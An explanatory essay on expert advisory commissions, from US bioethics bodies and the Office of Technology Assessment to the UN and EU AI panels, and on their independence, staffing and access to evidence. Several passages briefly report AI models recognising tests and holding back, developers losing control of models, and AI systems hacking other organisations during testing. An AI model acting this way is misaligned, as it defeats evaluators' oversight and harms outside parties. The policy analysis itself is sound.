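# Expert Advisory Commissions and Durable Rules for Fast-Moving AI

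## What advisory commissions do, and why fast AI progress is hard for them

An advisory commission is a body that a government or international organisation appoints to study a question and recommend what to do about it. It cannot make law. The model for many later commissions was created after a whistleblower revealed in 1972 that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor African American men in rural Alabama. Congress responded in 1974 by authorising the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, whose eleven members came from medicine, law, ethics, theology and other fields. Its 1978 *Belmont Report* became the standard reference for US rules on research with human beings. Other countries then set up their own bodies. *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems* (Pykett, Antanavičiūte and colleagues,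 2026) reports that by 2019 there were 124 national ethics committees in 100 countries, most of them working on bioethics.

Since 2018 governments have appointed similar bodies for artificial intelligence. Their members need time to gather evidence and agree on a text, and the systems they are studying change in the meantime. Bioethics commissions had the same problem in a milder form. It is still unclear whether such a panel can produce lasting rules for AI, and how a government would have to design it.

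An advisory commission hands its report to somebody else, who may adopt it, set it aside or do the opposite. By contrast, a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, can write binding rules under a statute and punish firms that break them. A court settles disputes under existing law, and its judgment binds the parties. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical specifications that firms adopt by choice, or because a contract or a law refers to them. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who ran the staff of a US bioethics commission in the early 1980s, called persuasion a commission's "only true power" while arguing for a new commission in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (Capron 2017).

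Some advisory bodies do more than give general advice. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on genetic engineering, also reviewed individual research proposals. Congress required federal agencies to respond publicly to recommendations from the commission that Capron served, and to give reasons. The EU's scientific panel on AI can issue a "qualified alert" under the AI Act, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, this alert lets the European Commission use its powers over the model's developer. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a narrower role, which it describes as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its members assess evidence and leave recommendations to governments.

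### The bodies and their dates

A one-off commission closes after reporting on its one task, while a standing panel continues from year to year and can return to a question. Britain's Warnock Committee, fifteen people under the philosopher Mary Warnock, was a one-off that met from 1982 to 1984, reported on assisted reproduction and disbanded. France's national ethics committee, founded in February 1983, is a standing panel, and by 2017 it had issued more than 120 reports under successive presidents. Most US bioethics commissions fall between the two. A president charters one, it writes several reports, and it lapses with the administration or soon after. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* calls these bodies term-limited.

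| Body | Dates | Founder | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | US Congress | Standing |
| National Commission (human subjects) | 1974–1978 | US Congress | One-off |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | 1974–2019 | NIH | Standing |
| Ethics Advisory Board | 1978–1980 | US health department | Standing, by intention |
| President's Commission (medical ethics) | 1980–1983 | US Congress | Term-limited |
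| Warnock Committee | 1982–1984 | UK government | One-off |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | 1988–1990 | US Congress | Term-limited |
| Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments | 1994–1995 | President Clinton | One-off |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | 1996–2001 | President Clinton | Term-limited |
| President's Council on Bioethics | 2001–2009 | President George W. Bush | Term-limited |
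| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | 2010–2016 | President Obama | Term-limited |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2018–2021 | US Congress | One-off |
| International AI Safety Report | Interim report May 2024; full reports January 2025 and February 2026 | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Recurring report |
| California working group on frontier AI models | September 2024–June 2025 | Governor Newsom | One-off |
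| UN scientific panel on AI | Resolution August 2025; first term February 2026–February 2029 | UN General Assembly | Standing |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Since June 2026 | European Commission | Standing |

Sources disagree on several of the older dates. Some count from the law or order that created a body, others from its first appointments or first meeting. The table follows Capron in dating the President's Commission from 1980, the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee from 1988 and the National Bioethics Advisory Commission from 1996, while the encyclopedia article gives 1978, 1986 and 1995. The encyclopedia article dates the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee from 1976, the year of the first NIH safety guidelines, but NIH had chartered it in October 1974. Capron dates the closing of the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee to 1990, and the encyclopedia article dates it to 1989. For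 the Ethics Advisory Board the table follows the encyclopedia article, while *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook‐Deegan, 2017) gives 1974 to 1979. Unlike the other bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment was an office of Congress with a permanent staff, under a board of senators and representatives. It is included because it also told lawmakers what a technology might do.

The AI bodies are just as mixed. Congress established the National Security Commission on AI through a defence act on 13 August 2018 and asked its fifteen members to consider what the country needed for AI in national security (Chinascope, *Expert Group Issued Artificial Intelligence Report*). They voted unanimously for a final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). The International AI Safety Report has no fixed membership in the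 ordinary sense. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each named a representative to its advisory panel. The report series grew out of an interim report, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*.

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Minkara, writing for the UN's Washington office, dates the founding resolution to 26 August 2025. The EU panel has 60 experts on renewable two-year terms. The European Commission announced them on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

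### Independence, speed, technical depth and lasting influence

Brian and Cook‐Deegan point out that there are no agreed criteria for judging a national bioethics committee, so any set of criteria is partly a choice. Four criteria suit the question of rules for a fast-moving technology.

Independence is the freedom to reach and publish a conclusion that the sponsor dislikes. US bioethics commissions have worked at arm's length from the government, which pays, supplies information and often picks the topics, while the members organise their own deliberations. Schwartz (2017), in *A Broader Bioethics*, finds the case for their independence strong, though he notes that a body the government creates and funds can only be so independent. He also finds that officials have ignored or rejected their advice fairly often. Advisers who work side by side with officials may give more usable advice, but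 they are somewhat less independent and appear even less so. A commission designed for independence may therefore have less influence.

Fast AI progress is hard for advisory panels because of the lag between the evidence a panel uses and the day a rule based on it takes effect. The time a panel spends writing is only part of that lag. Congress took more than two years to appoint the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which first met in September 1988, less than a week before its original expiry date. A fight over abortion then froze its funding, and it closed without issuing a report.

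Technical depth is a commission's ability to establish facts about the technology for itself. This is harder for AI than it was for syphilis research or embryo culture, because private firms hold most of the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share. People disagree about whether commission members need technical expertise themselves. Capron would fill the commission with thoughtful people from varied backgrounds and put specialists among the staff, consultants and witnesses. The EU instead recruited specialists in capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power.

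A panel has lasting influence if its work leads to a durable rule. "Durable" can mean that the rule stays in force or that it still fits the technology it governs. United States rules on embryo research were durable only in the first sense. They barred federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) unless an ethics advisory board had first reviewed the proposal. The government closed the Ethics Advisory Board in 1980, partly because policymakers did not see how its job differed from that of the new President's Commission. Without a board to review proposals, IVF research could not receive federal money. The resulting moratorium on embryo research lasted fifteen years, according to the encyclopedia article. During that time, private clinics turned IVF from an experiment into an ordinary treatment. The funding restriction stayed in force mostly because no board existed to carry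 out the required reviews.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is still easy to change course, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects show only once people have built products from it, sold them at scale and arranged social and economic life around them, and that this same process makes the technology hard to change.

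The date a one-off commission is appointed largely determines which half of the dilemma its members face, too little evidence or too little time to act. The Warnock Committee began work four years after the first IVF birth, when there were patients and clinics to study and the industry was still small enough to license. The National Security Commission on AI finished twenty-one months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its members could not study the product that brought general-purpose AI to the public. If they had waited, they would have had little time to act before it spread, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

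In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described an "evidence dilemma". According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, policymakers need evidence before they take consequential decisions, yet firm evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge assumed that those who wait will at least end up knowing what they are dealing with. The panel's account of AI testing undermines that assumption. Models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models have memorised the answers in training, and some can recognise that they are being tested and could hold back. A commission might therefore arrive late and still lack good evidence about the models on sale that month, because the best studies concern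 earlier ones.

The panel nevertheless judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", pointing to tests that run in changing environments instead of fixed question sets, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. These are reasonable goals, but the panel conceded that few organisations have invested enough to build the harder tests, so its optimism depends on work that others have yet to do.

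A standing panel does not have to pick one moment to report. The UN panel plans an annual report with thematic briefs in between, and a notice of one such brief, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is dated 20 November 2026. Capacity-building is important to many member states, but it is not the fastest-moving part of the subject. The EU panel is a better example of quick response. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. By late November, its members had contributed questions to formal requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This took only weeks, but the panel was helping to enforce an existing law, which is much easier than getting a new rule adopted.

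### Other reasons for appointing a commission

Governments often have reasons for appointing commissions besides wanting good rules. Brian and Cook‐Deegan list defusing controversy and delaying decisions among the recognised uses of a bioethics commission, alongside drafting regulations and educating the public. Capron says some commissions serve as a "dumping ground" for an issue that officials would like to be rid of but must appear to take seriously.

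A commission can calm a public controversy. In 1980 the main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations in the United States warned President Carter about the dangers of genetic engineering, and his science adviser referred the issue to the President's Commission. Its 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, calmed the more alarmed critics, proposed ways for federal agencies to continue overseeing the field, and in Capron's view helped prevent draconian laws. A commission can also give a politician cover. When an NIH panel recommended in 1994 that the government permit the creation of embryos for research, President Clinton rejected the proposal within hours but adopted many of the panel's others. Brian and Cook‐Deegan note that the panel's boldness let him position himself to its right.

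Some scholars go further and argue that ethics committees have a purely symbolic function, which is to confer legitimacy. A related criticism is that these committees have little practical effect, but Pykett and colleagues, who interviewed 60 advisers and civil servants in Australia, Germany and Britain, treat that claim as untested. It does seem clear that a panel can fail all four tests and still satisfy the people who appointed it.

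Pausing for reflection did little harm in the case of gene splicing, because the first approved trial of human gene therapy began in 1990, eight years after the commission reported. The same delay matters more with AI. The UN panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a government appoints an AI commission to cool a dispute, the dispute may have moved to different systems by the time the commission reports.

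A lasting rule is not always desirable. Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer choices they could correct, and to reduce the dogmatism of experts. These remedies had little to do with finding the right rule and fixing it in place, and on this view a rule that is easy to revise may serve better than one that survives for decades. Collingridge also thought that a society can change course more easily with many small units of production than with a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, looks much more like the few large units, since the UN panel found that only a handful of actors have trained such models.

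## Who appoints, pays and can remove the experts

A panel's freedom to publish something its sponsor dislikes depends largely on arrangements made before its members first meet: who picks and pays them, who hires the staff, how long members serve, who can dismiss them, and what other income they may have. US health and bioethics panels have had problems with every one of these.

### Staff and money

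Congress placed the National Commission, which wrote the *Belmont Report*, inside the National Institutes of Health, whose own research it had to judge. The health secretary chose the eleven members. NIH chose the executive director, a career official named Charles Lowe, who hired the staff director and the staff, including two people from his own office. Gray (1995), who worked on the commission's staff, writes in *Bioethics Commissions* that Lowe took an active part in running the work, and that people began to see a conflict between his NIH job and the commission's duty to examine NIH research. Within months the members asked him to resign.

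From then on the staff answered to the members. Michael Yesley, a government lawyer recruited from the Commerce Department, stayed on as staff director. His team searched the transcript of each monthly meeting for what the members wanted, drafted text from it and mailed the draft to them ten days before the next meeting. The members had also elected their own chair, Kenneth Ryan, who headed obstetrics and gynaecology at Harvard Medical School. The commission thus gained an independence that its founding law had not given it. This depended on members who were willing to confront their host agency in their first few months, which the founder of a commission cannot count on.

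Money caused the two commissions less trouble. The National Commission's budget was an internal NIH matter. The President's Commission was an independent agency, but it had to bargain each year with the White House budget office and with Congress. It was authorized to spend $5 million a year and spent less than $4 million in total. Gray thinks that either sponsor could have used the budget as leverage and that neither did. Congress later used funding against two other bodies. It froze the funds of the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee during the abortion dispute, and in 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. Ending an office's funding takes less effort than repeal and attracts less notice.

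### Length of term

President Carter appointed Morris Abram to chair the President's Commission, and people saw the job as thanks for Abram's help in Carter's election. Abram had received experimental treatment for a life-threatening disease but was otherwise a layman on most of the commission's topics. He picked Alexander Capron as staff director and relied on him, and Capron hired specialists in law, philosophy, sociology and medicine.

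The members had staggered terms of two, three or four years. After Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, the terms ran out on schedule, and eight of the eleven members were new in the commission's last year. Designers often recommend staggered terms to keep a single president from filling a whole panel at once, but here they let one president replace most of it. Two other members had already left in the first year because the law barred federal employees from serving. In all, 21 people sat in 11 seats, and only three of them, Abram included, served from beginning to end. The National Commission kept the same members throughout, except for two who died.

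When Gray surveyed both groups in 1993, six of the nine living members of the National Commission returned his questionnaire, as did five of the 18 members and nine of the 12 staff he wrote to from the President's Commission. He takes this as a sign of who felt they owned the work. The President's Commission still produced its most cited report, on forgoing life-sustaining treatment, in 1983, after the change of members. It had chosen the topic itself, under a clause that let it add subjects. A strong staff seems to have kept the project going through an election that replaced most of the people nominally in charge, though this helps only if the new members leave the staff alone.

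### Removal and closure

A president who creates a panel by executive order can reshape or end it just as easily. President George W. Bush set up his Council on Bioethics in 2001. In 2003 the bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained in *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the White House had chosen the council's chair, staff director and members to match the president's opposition to abortion. He added that the administration had settled its positions on stem cells and cloning without waiting for the council's advice.

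In February 2004 the White House replaced two members of the President's Council on Bioethics, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. Both had sided with the minority that wanted to allow regulated research on cloned embryos. The White House said that their terms had already expired. Blackburn attributed her removal to her disagreements with the administration, while the chair, Leon Kass, denied that politics had played any part. Short renewable terms make the motive hard to prove either way, because a sponsor can drop a critic without dismissing anyone. The remaining members may still conclude that the critic was dropped for dissenting.

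The Obama administration closed the council in June 2009, a few months before its charter ran out, saying it wanted a body that would offer practical policy options. The replacement lasted until the end of Obama's presidency, and the next president did not appoint one. Five years later, Wolf, Charo and colleagues called for a new commission in *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, listing the pandemic, gene editing and artificial intelligence among the subjects it could have addressed.

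Caplan proposed taking most of the appointments away from politicians. The president and Congress would each choose some members, but bodies such as the National Academies would choose the majority. The commission would have a real budget, a professional staff and a tenure longer than any presidential or congressional term. But dividing appointments can lead to deadlock. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee. Wolf and colleagues trace the halt in the committee's work to the board's failure to agree on how to fill one vacancy.

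### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Its advice has unusual weight because federal law requires health insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends, at no cost to patients. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest. Two days later he began naming replacements. He also barred medical societies, which he called special interest groups, from the working groups that review evidence and draft the committee's recommendations.

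In June the new committee voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In September it downgraded the COVID vaccine from a routine recommendation to a decision for each patient and doctor. In December it voted 8 to 3 to do the same for the hepatitis B shot given to newborns whose mothers test negative. The CDC adopted all three recommendations. Then in January 2026 the CDC's leadership cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 on the recommendation of the heads of three other health agencies. It did not consult the committee, even though the secretary had chosen the members himself.

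Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, held on 16 March that the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups were likely to win their lawsuit. The judge relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in relation to its job. He found that, "even under the most generous reading", only six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. According to the government's *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), he considered the appointees one by one and stayed 13 of the 15 appointments. He also stayed the three votes and the January schedule. Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) notes that the order is a pause while the case continues, so the lawfulness of the changes remains undecided.

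The ruling neither reinstated the 17 people Kennedy had removed nor left the country with a working committee. The government appealed only over the appointments, accepting the loss of the votes and the schedule for the time being. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said the committee could not meet because a court might block any new appointee as well (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The government says the committee has no quorum to advise on flu shots and other vaccines. The chief judge of the appeals court was troubled that Murphy had not explained the legal basis for blocking the appointees. By the hearing, ACIP had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*, listed no appeals court ruling as of late October, and on 10 November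 the headline of IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) still described the matter as open.

A legal test of balance can undo bad appointments, which took nine months in this case, but it cannot supply good replacements. In the meantime, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and doctors had to choose between two sets of official-looking advice. Kennedy warned that recommendations departing from the CDC's list would not carry the same liability protection.

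American law also makes it hard to give a panel both legal force and members with secure positions. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, concerned a different group of health advisers whose recommendations also bind insurers. The Court upheld their appointment by the secretary, largely because he can remove them at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. On that reasoning, a panel whose advice triggers legal duties must either answer to a cabinet officer or have members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. This requirement does not apply to a panel that only advises, and the medical groups suing Kennedy argued that ACIP is still mainly a panel of that kind. Governments that let AI advisers set legal duties directly, for example by fixing a threshold, may also make those advisers easier to control.

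### The UN panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General had to publish criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 people, whom the Assembly then appointed for three years in a personal capacity. He had to weigh expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN system.

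Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. They must commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, and they choose the subjects of their thematic briefs. Their remit excludes military uses of AI.

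The UN provides the secretariat "within existing resources", meaning with no new money. The Assembly encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily and to disclose their contributions publicly. This arrangement keeps any one government from cutting off the panel's funding through the UN budget, but it leaves the work dependent on donors, some of whom may develop AI. Public disclosure is the only safeguard against their influence, and it works only if someone checks the list of donors and objects.

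The panel presents its annual report at a yearly UN conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its co-chairs answer to the Assembly in discussions up to twice a year. No clause requires the UN or its member states to approve the findings, so the panel can publish what its members agree on. The resolution also contains no procedure for removing a member before the three-year term ends. However, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel during a review at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029. Members who hope for a second term have some reason to avoid offending the states that vote in the Assembly.

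The selection was quick by UN standards. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports that the Secretary-General opened the call in October 2025 and published his list on 4 February 2026. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that more than 2,600 people applied. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the applicants. The Secretary-General called the review independent. It was independent of governments, but its independence from the UN is less obvious because all three reviewers are part of the UN system.

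The Assembly approved the list on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, had insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian governments, and criticised the selection as "nontransparent".

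The charge of overreach seems weak, since the panel cannot make recommendations, let alone rules. The complaint about selection is stronger. The criteria were public, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government that objected to one name had to oppose or abstain on all 40. Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports its delegate's objection that the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly still appointed him. Candidates may have to disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not specify who decides whether a conflict disqualifies them. Britain voted for the list but urged the members to agree on and publish working rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

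American objections matter more than the vote suggests, because many of the companies whose models the panel studies are American. The United States has two members on the panel, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and the linguist Martha Palmer, retired from the University of Colorado. China also has two. Because each nationality is limited to two members, the two leading AI countries hold four of the 40 seats. The limit protects the panel from capture by either country, but it also leaves the panel with few members from the places where people build the most advanced systems.

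### Whether industry ties bias advice

The best evidence on paid advisers comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs and publishes their votes and the financial interests they report. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Milbank Quarterly, 2014), the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to compare how members with ties to the drug's maker voted with how members without ties voted.

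Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members without ties. If a member without ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting in favour, a member with such a tie would have a chance of roughly 60 per cent. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds, or a chance of about 83 per cent on the same assumption. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members without ties. Their odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

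These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire advisers who already think well of their products. The cause matters less to someone designing a panel, because a panel that includes such advisers will tend to favour those products either way. But in a 2006 study of 221 FDA meetings, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made the margins less favourable to the drugs in most cases, but would not have reversed the majority in any of them.

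Disclosure before a vote cannot reveal payments that come later. In 2018 Charles Piller, a reporter at the journal Science, examined 107 doctors who had voted on FDA panels. In the years after their votes, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of the drugs they had voted to approve, or from those companies' competitors. This does not show that the doctors expected the money when they voted, but a rule limited to current interests would not cover it.

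Conflict-of-interest rules can also work. Genevieve Kanter (formerly Pham-Kanter) and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Kennedy removed the whole committee in 2025, giving conflicts of interest as his reason. A charge of bias can be a pretext as well as a concern, and a panel with a good public record is better placed to answer it in court and in the press, even though the record did not save these members' seats.

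### Experts who work for the developers

AI makes this problem harder because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. The National Security Commission on AI shows how far a government may go to get their knowledge. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz of Oracle, and senior AI researchers from Microsoft and Google. These companies sell computing to the US government, and the commission recommended large increases in federal spending on AI. Its members may well have reached that view on the merits, as many people without a stake did, but readers of the report cannot tell, and that doubt weakens the panel's credibility.

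The FDA findings carry over to AI only in part. A developer's employee, who draws a salary and often holds shares, has a far stronger tie than someone paid a consulting fee. The tie is also exclusive, and exclusive ties were the kind associated with biased votes. That supports keeping such employees off a panel, as the EU does by barring employees of AI providers from its scientific panel. The more reassuring finding, about members with ties to several companies, is less likely to hold for AI. An FDA committee judges one company's drug, so a payment from a rival may offset a payment from that company. An AI panel mostly advises on rules for the whole industry, and competing developers often agree on how strict those rules should be, so an academic with grants from three of them is not balanced on that question.

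Excluding AI developers' employees from a commission doesn't guarantee its independence. University researchers often depend on the same companies for computing credits, grants or early access to models. People also change jobs quickly in this field, so an expert with no ties this year may have a job offer from a developer next year.

The law that created the National Commission required exactly five of its eleven members to be researchers who worked with human subjects. This gave the people under scrutiny enough seats to explain how research was really done, but too few to outvote the others. An AI panel could reserve a minority of seats for developers' staff, or hear them as witnesses without giving them a vote. Either way, the voting majority would rely on people with a stake in the outcome for some of its information, so it would have to be able to check what they say.

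The UN's rules are lighter than either of these. The only employees it bars are its own, so a developer's employee may serve if they disclose the job. At most two members may share an affiliation, such as a company. The resolution has no cooling-off period, so a member can join a developer the day after leaving the panel.

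## How a panel gets the technical facts

A panel that depends on developers for some of its information also needs other sources. Its members can read published research, hire expert staff, or pay outsiders for studies. They can also test the technology or get data from its makers, but only if a law or the makers allow it. The bioethics commissions mostly managed with published research, staff and paid studies, because doctors published their results in journals and their hospitals could be surveyed. AI developers publish much less about their newest models.

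### Published research and witnesses

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both rely on experts who review other people's findings instead of testing models themselves. This costs little, and anyone can check the citations. But a review is only as current as the papers it cites, and outside researchers need months to study a model after they get access.

Panels with fewer specialists rely more on witnesses. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, in *Regulating AI* (July 2026), studied the committees that US states have set up to advise on AI. They ran up to 64 web searches for each state and counted only committees formed by the legislature or the executive. They found committees in 31 states and read the reports published in 18 of them. The 18 reports ran from 5 to 100 pages, and most dated from 2023 to 2025. They drew up a list of themes from seven randomly sampled reports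 and applied it to all 18. They also scored how fully each report covered AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education.

The committees had trouble defining AI. Some reports contained no definition, and the main purpose of Oregon's committee was to produce one. Other committees used terms such as "high-risk" and "misuse" without explaining what they covered. Arkansas's committee, for instance, recommended legal protections against misuse of AI without defining misuse.

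Migineishvili and colleagues argue that this vagueness often led committees to recommend more deliberation, more data or another committee. Connecticut's group proposed a permanent advisory committee. Georgia's group urged legislators to keep monitoring and updating state law but didn't name a law to update. They also cite Vermont's task force, which advised against new AI regulations in 2020. Poor definitions may not explain every case, though, since Vermont's members could have understood AI well enough and thought it too early for rules.

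The committees also missed some risks. None of the 18 reports mentioned AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which appears in 48 per cent of the research papers the team used for comparison. Only about one report in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 per cent of the papers. The researchers admit the comparison is lopsided, because the papers come from a database of works written to classify AI risks. Many committees were mainly asking how their state's own agencies should use AI. Still, the omission soon mattered, because by August 2026 systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations during testing, as Taylor recounts in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026).

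Who the committees heard from may be part of the explanation. New Jersey's consulted 35 outside people, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's heard from Microsoft and Google. Company witnesses often know the technology best, but legislators without technical staff can't easily tell when a witness leaves something out. The findings may not apply to more specialised panels. The California document in the study is the state's 2023 report on generative AI, not the later work of Governor Newsom's group on frontier models.

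### Hired staff: the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when many members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts in disputes over projects such as a supersonic airliner. OTA's permanent staff wrote its reports and the office alone was responsible for them, whereas a commission's members put their names to its conclusions.

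Studies began with a request from a congressional committee. The office's board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, had to approve major studies. The staff then recruited an advisory panel for each one, usually mixing independent experts with people who had a stake in the subject. The panel criticised the plan and later the drafts, but it did not write the report or vote on it. Staff members did the analysis with help from contractors and sent a draft to outside reviewers, often dozens of them. In the final version, they set out several policy options with the likely consequences of each and left the choice to Congress.

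By 1995 OTA had 143 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, and it had published roughly 750 reports. A full assessment usually took eighteen months to two years.

The Office of Technology Assessment finished shorter papers faster, including one on bioethics commissions. In September 1992, three senators asked what past commissions could teach Congress if it decided to create another. In December the office held a one-day workshop with fifteen people, including the former staff directors Alexander Capron and Michael Yesley. A small project team and several contractors wrote the paper, *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy*, which the office published in June 1993, nine months after the request. The paper covers what form a new commission could take and what might make it work. The staff deliberately left out whether Congress should create one, and noted that the workshop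 participants did not necessarily endorse the text.

This arrangement let OTA use people with strong views, and even commercial interests, without giving them control of the conclusions. It also meant that a report had no distinguished panel to defend it when someone attacked it. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA's staff kept to neutral analysis because they served committees of both parties and could not risk alienating either.

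OTA closed in September 1995 despite its neutrality. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. OTA was small and had no voters behind it. Critics said its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives had distrusted it since 1984, when it published a paper dismissing the prospect of the near-perfect missile shield that President Reagan wanted. The House voted to keep a smaller version of the office, but the final budget funded only its closure.

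No single body took over OTA's work. Members of Congress turned to the Congressional Research Service, which mostly summarises existing knowledge, and to the National Academies, whose studies are also slow. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began a trial of technology assessments, and in 2019 it created a larger science and technology team that now does them regularly. The House proposed $6 million to reopen OTA that year, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

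The auditor's team has permanent specialists, and its reports now include policy options, so Congress has recovered much of what it lost in 1995. OTA's staff were already in place when a question arrived, which is true of few AI panels. A new commission has to recruit before it can begin. A permanent staff can also follow a subject between reports, which should matter more in AI than in most of the fields OTA covered. But OTA's analysts worked largely from published material and what companies and agencies agreed to tell them. Good analysts can spot a weak claim about an unreleased AI model, but they cannot measure the model without access to it.

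### Commissioned studies

A panel can pay for evidence that nobody has collected. The National Commission hired survey researchers at the University of Michigan to find out how the boards that review research on human subjects were working. The team interviewed researchers, board members and research subjects at about 60 institutions. The commission had less success with another contracted project, a study of future technology that Congress had ordered.

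Few commissions get the access to records that the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had. President Clinton ordered federal agencies to search their files for records of radiation experiments and hand them over, and the committee collected several hundred thousand pages. It also paid for research into whether conditions had improved since the Cold War, through interviews with nearly 1,900 patients and a review of 125 recent research proposals. Clinton could open the files because the government had run or funded the experiments. The files on frontier AI belong to private companies, so a president's order to federal agencies does not reach them.

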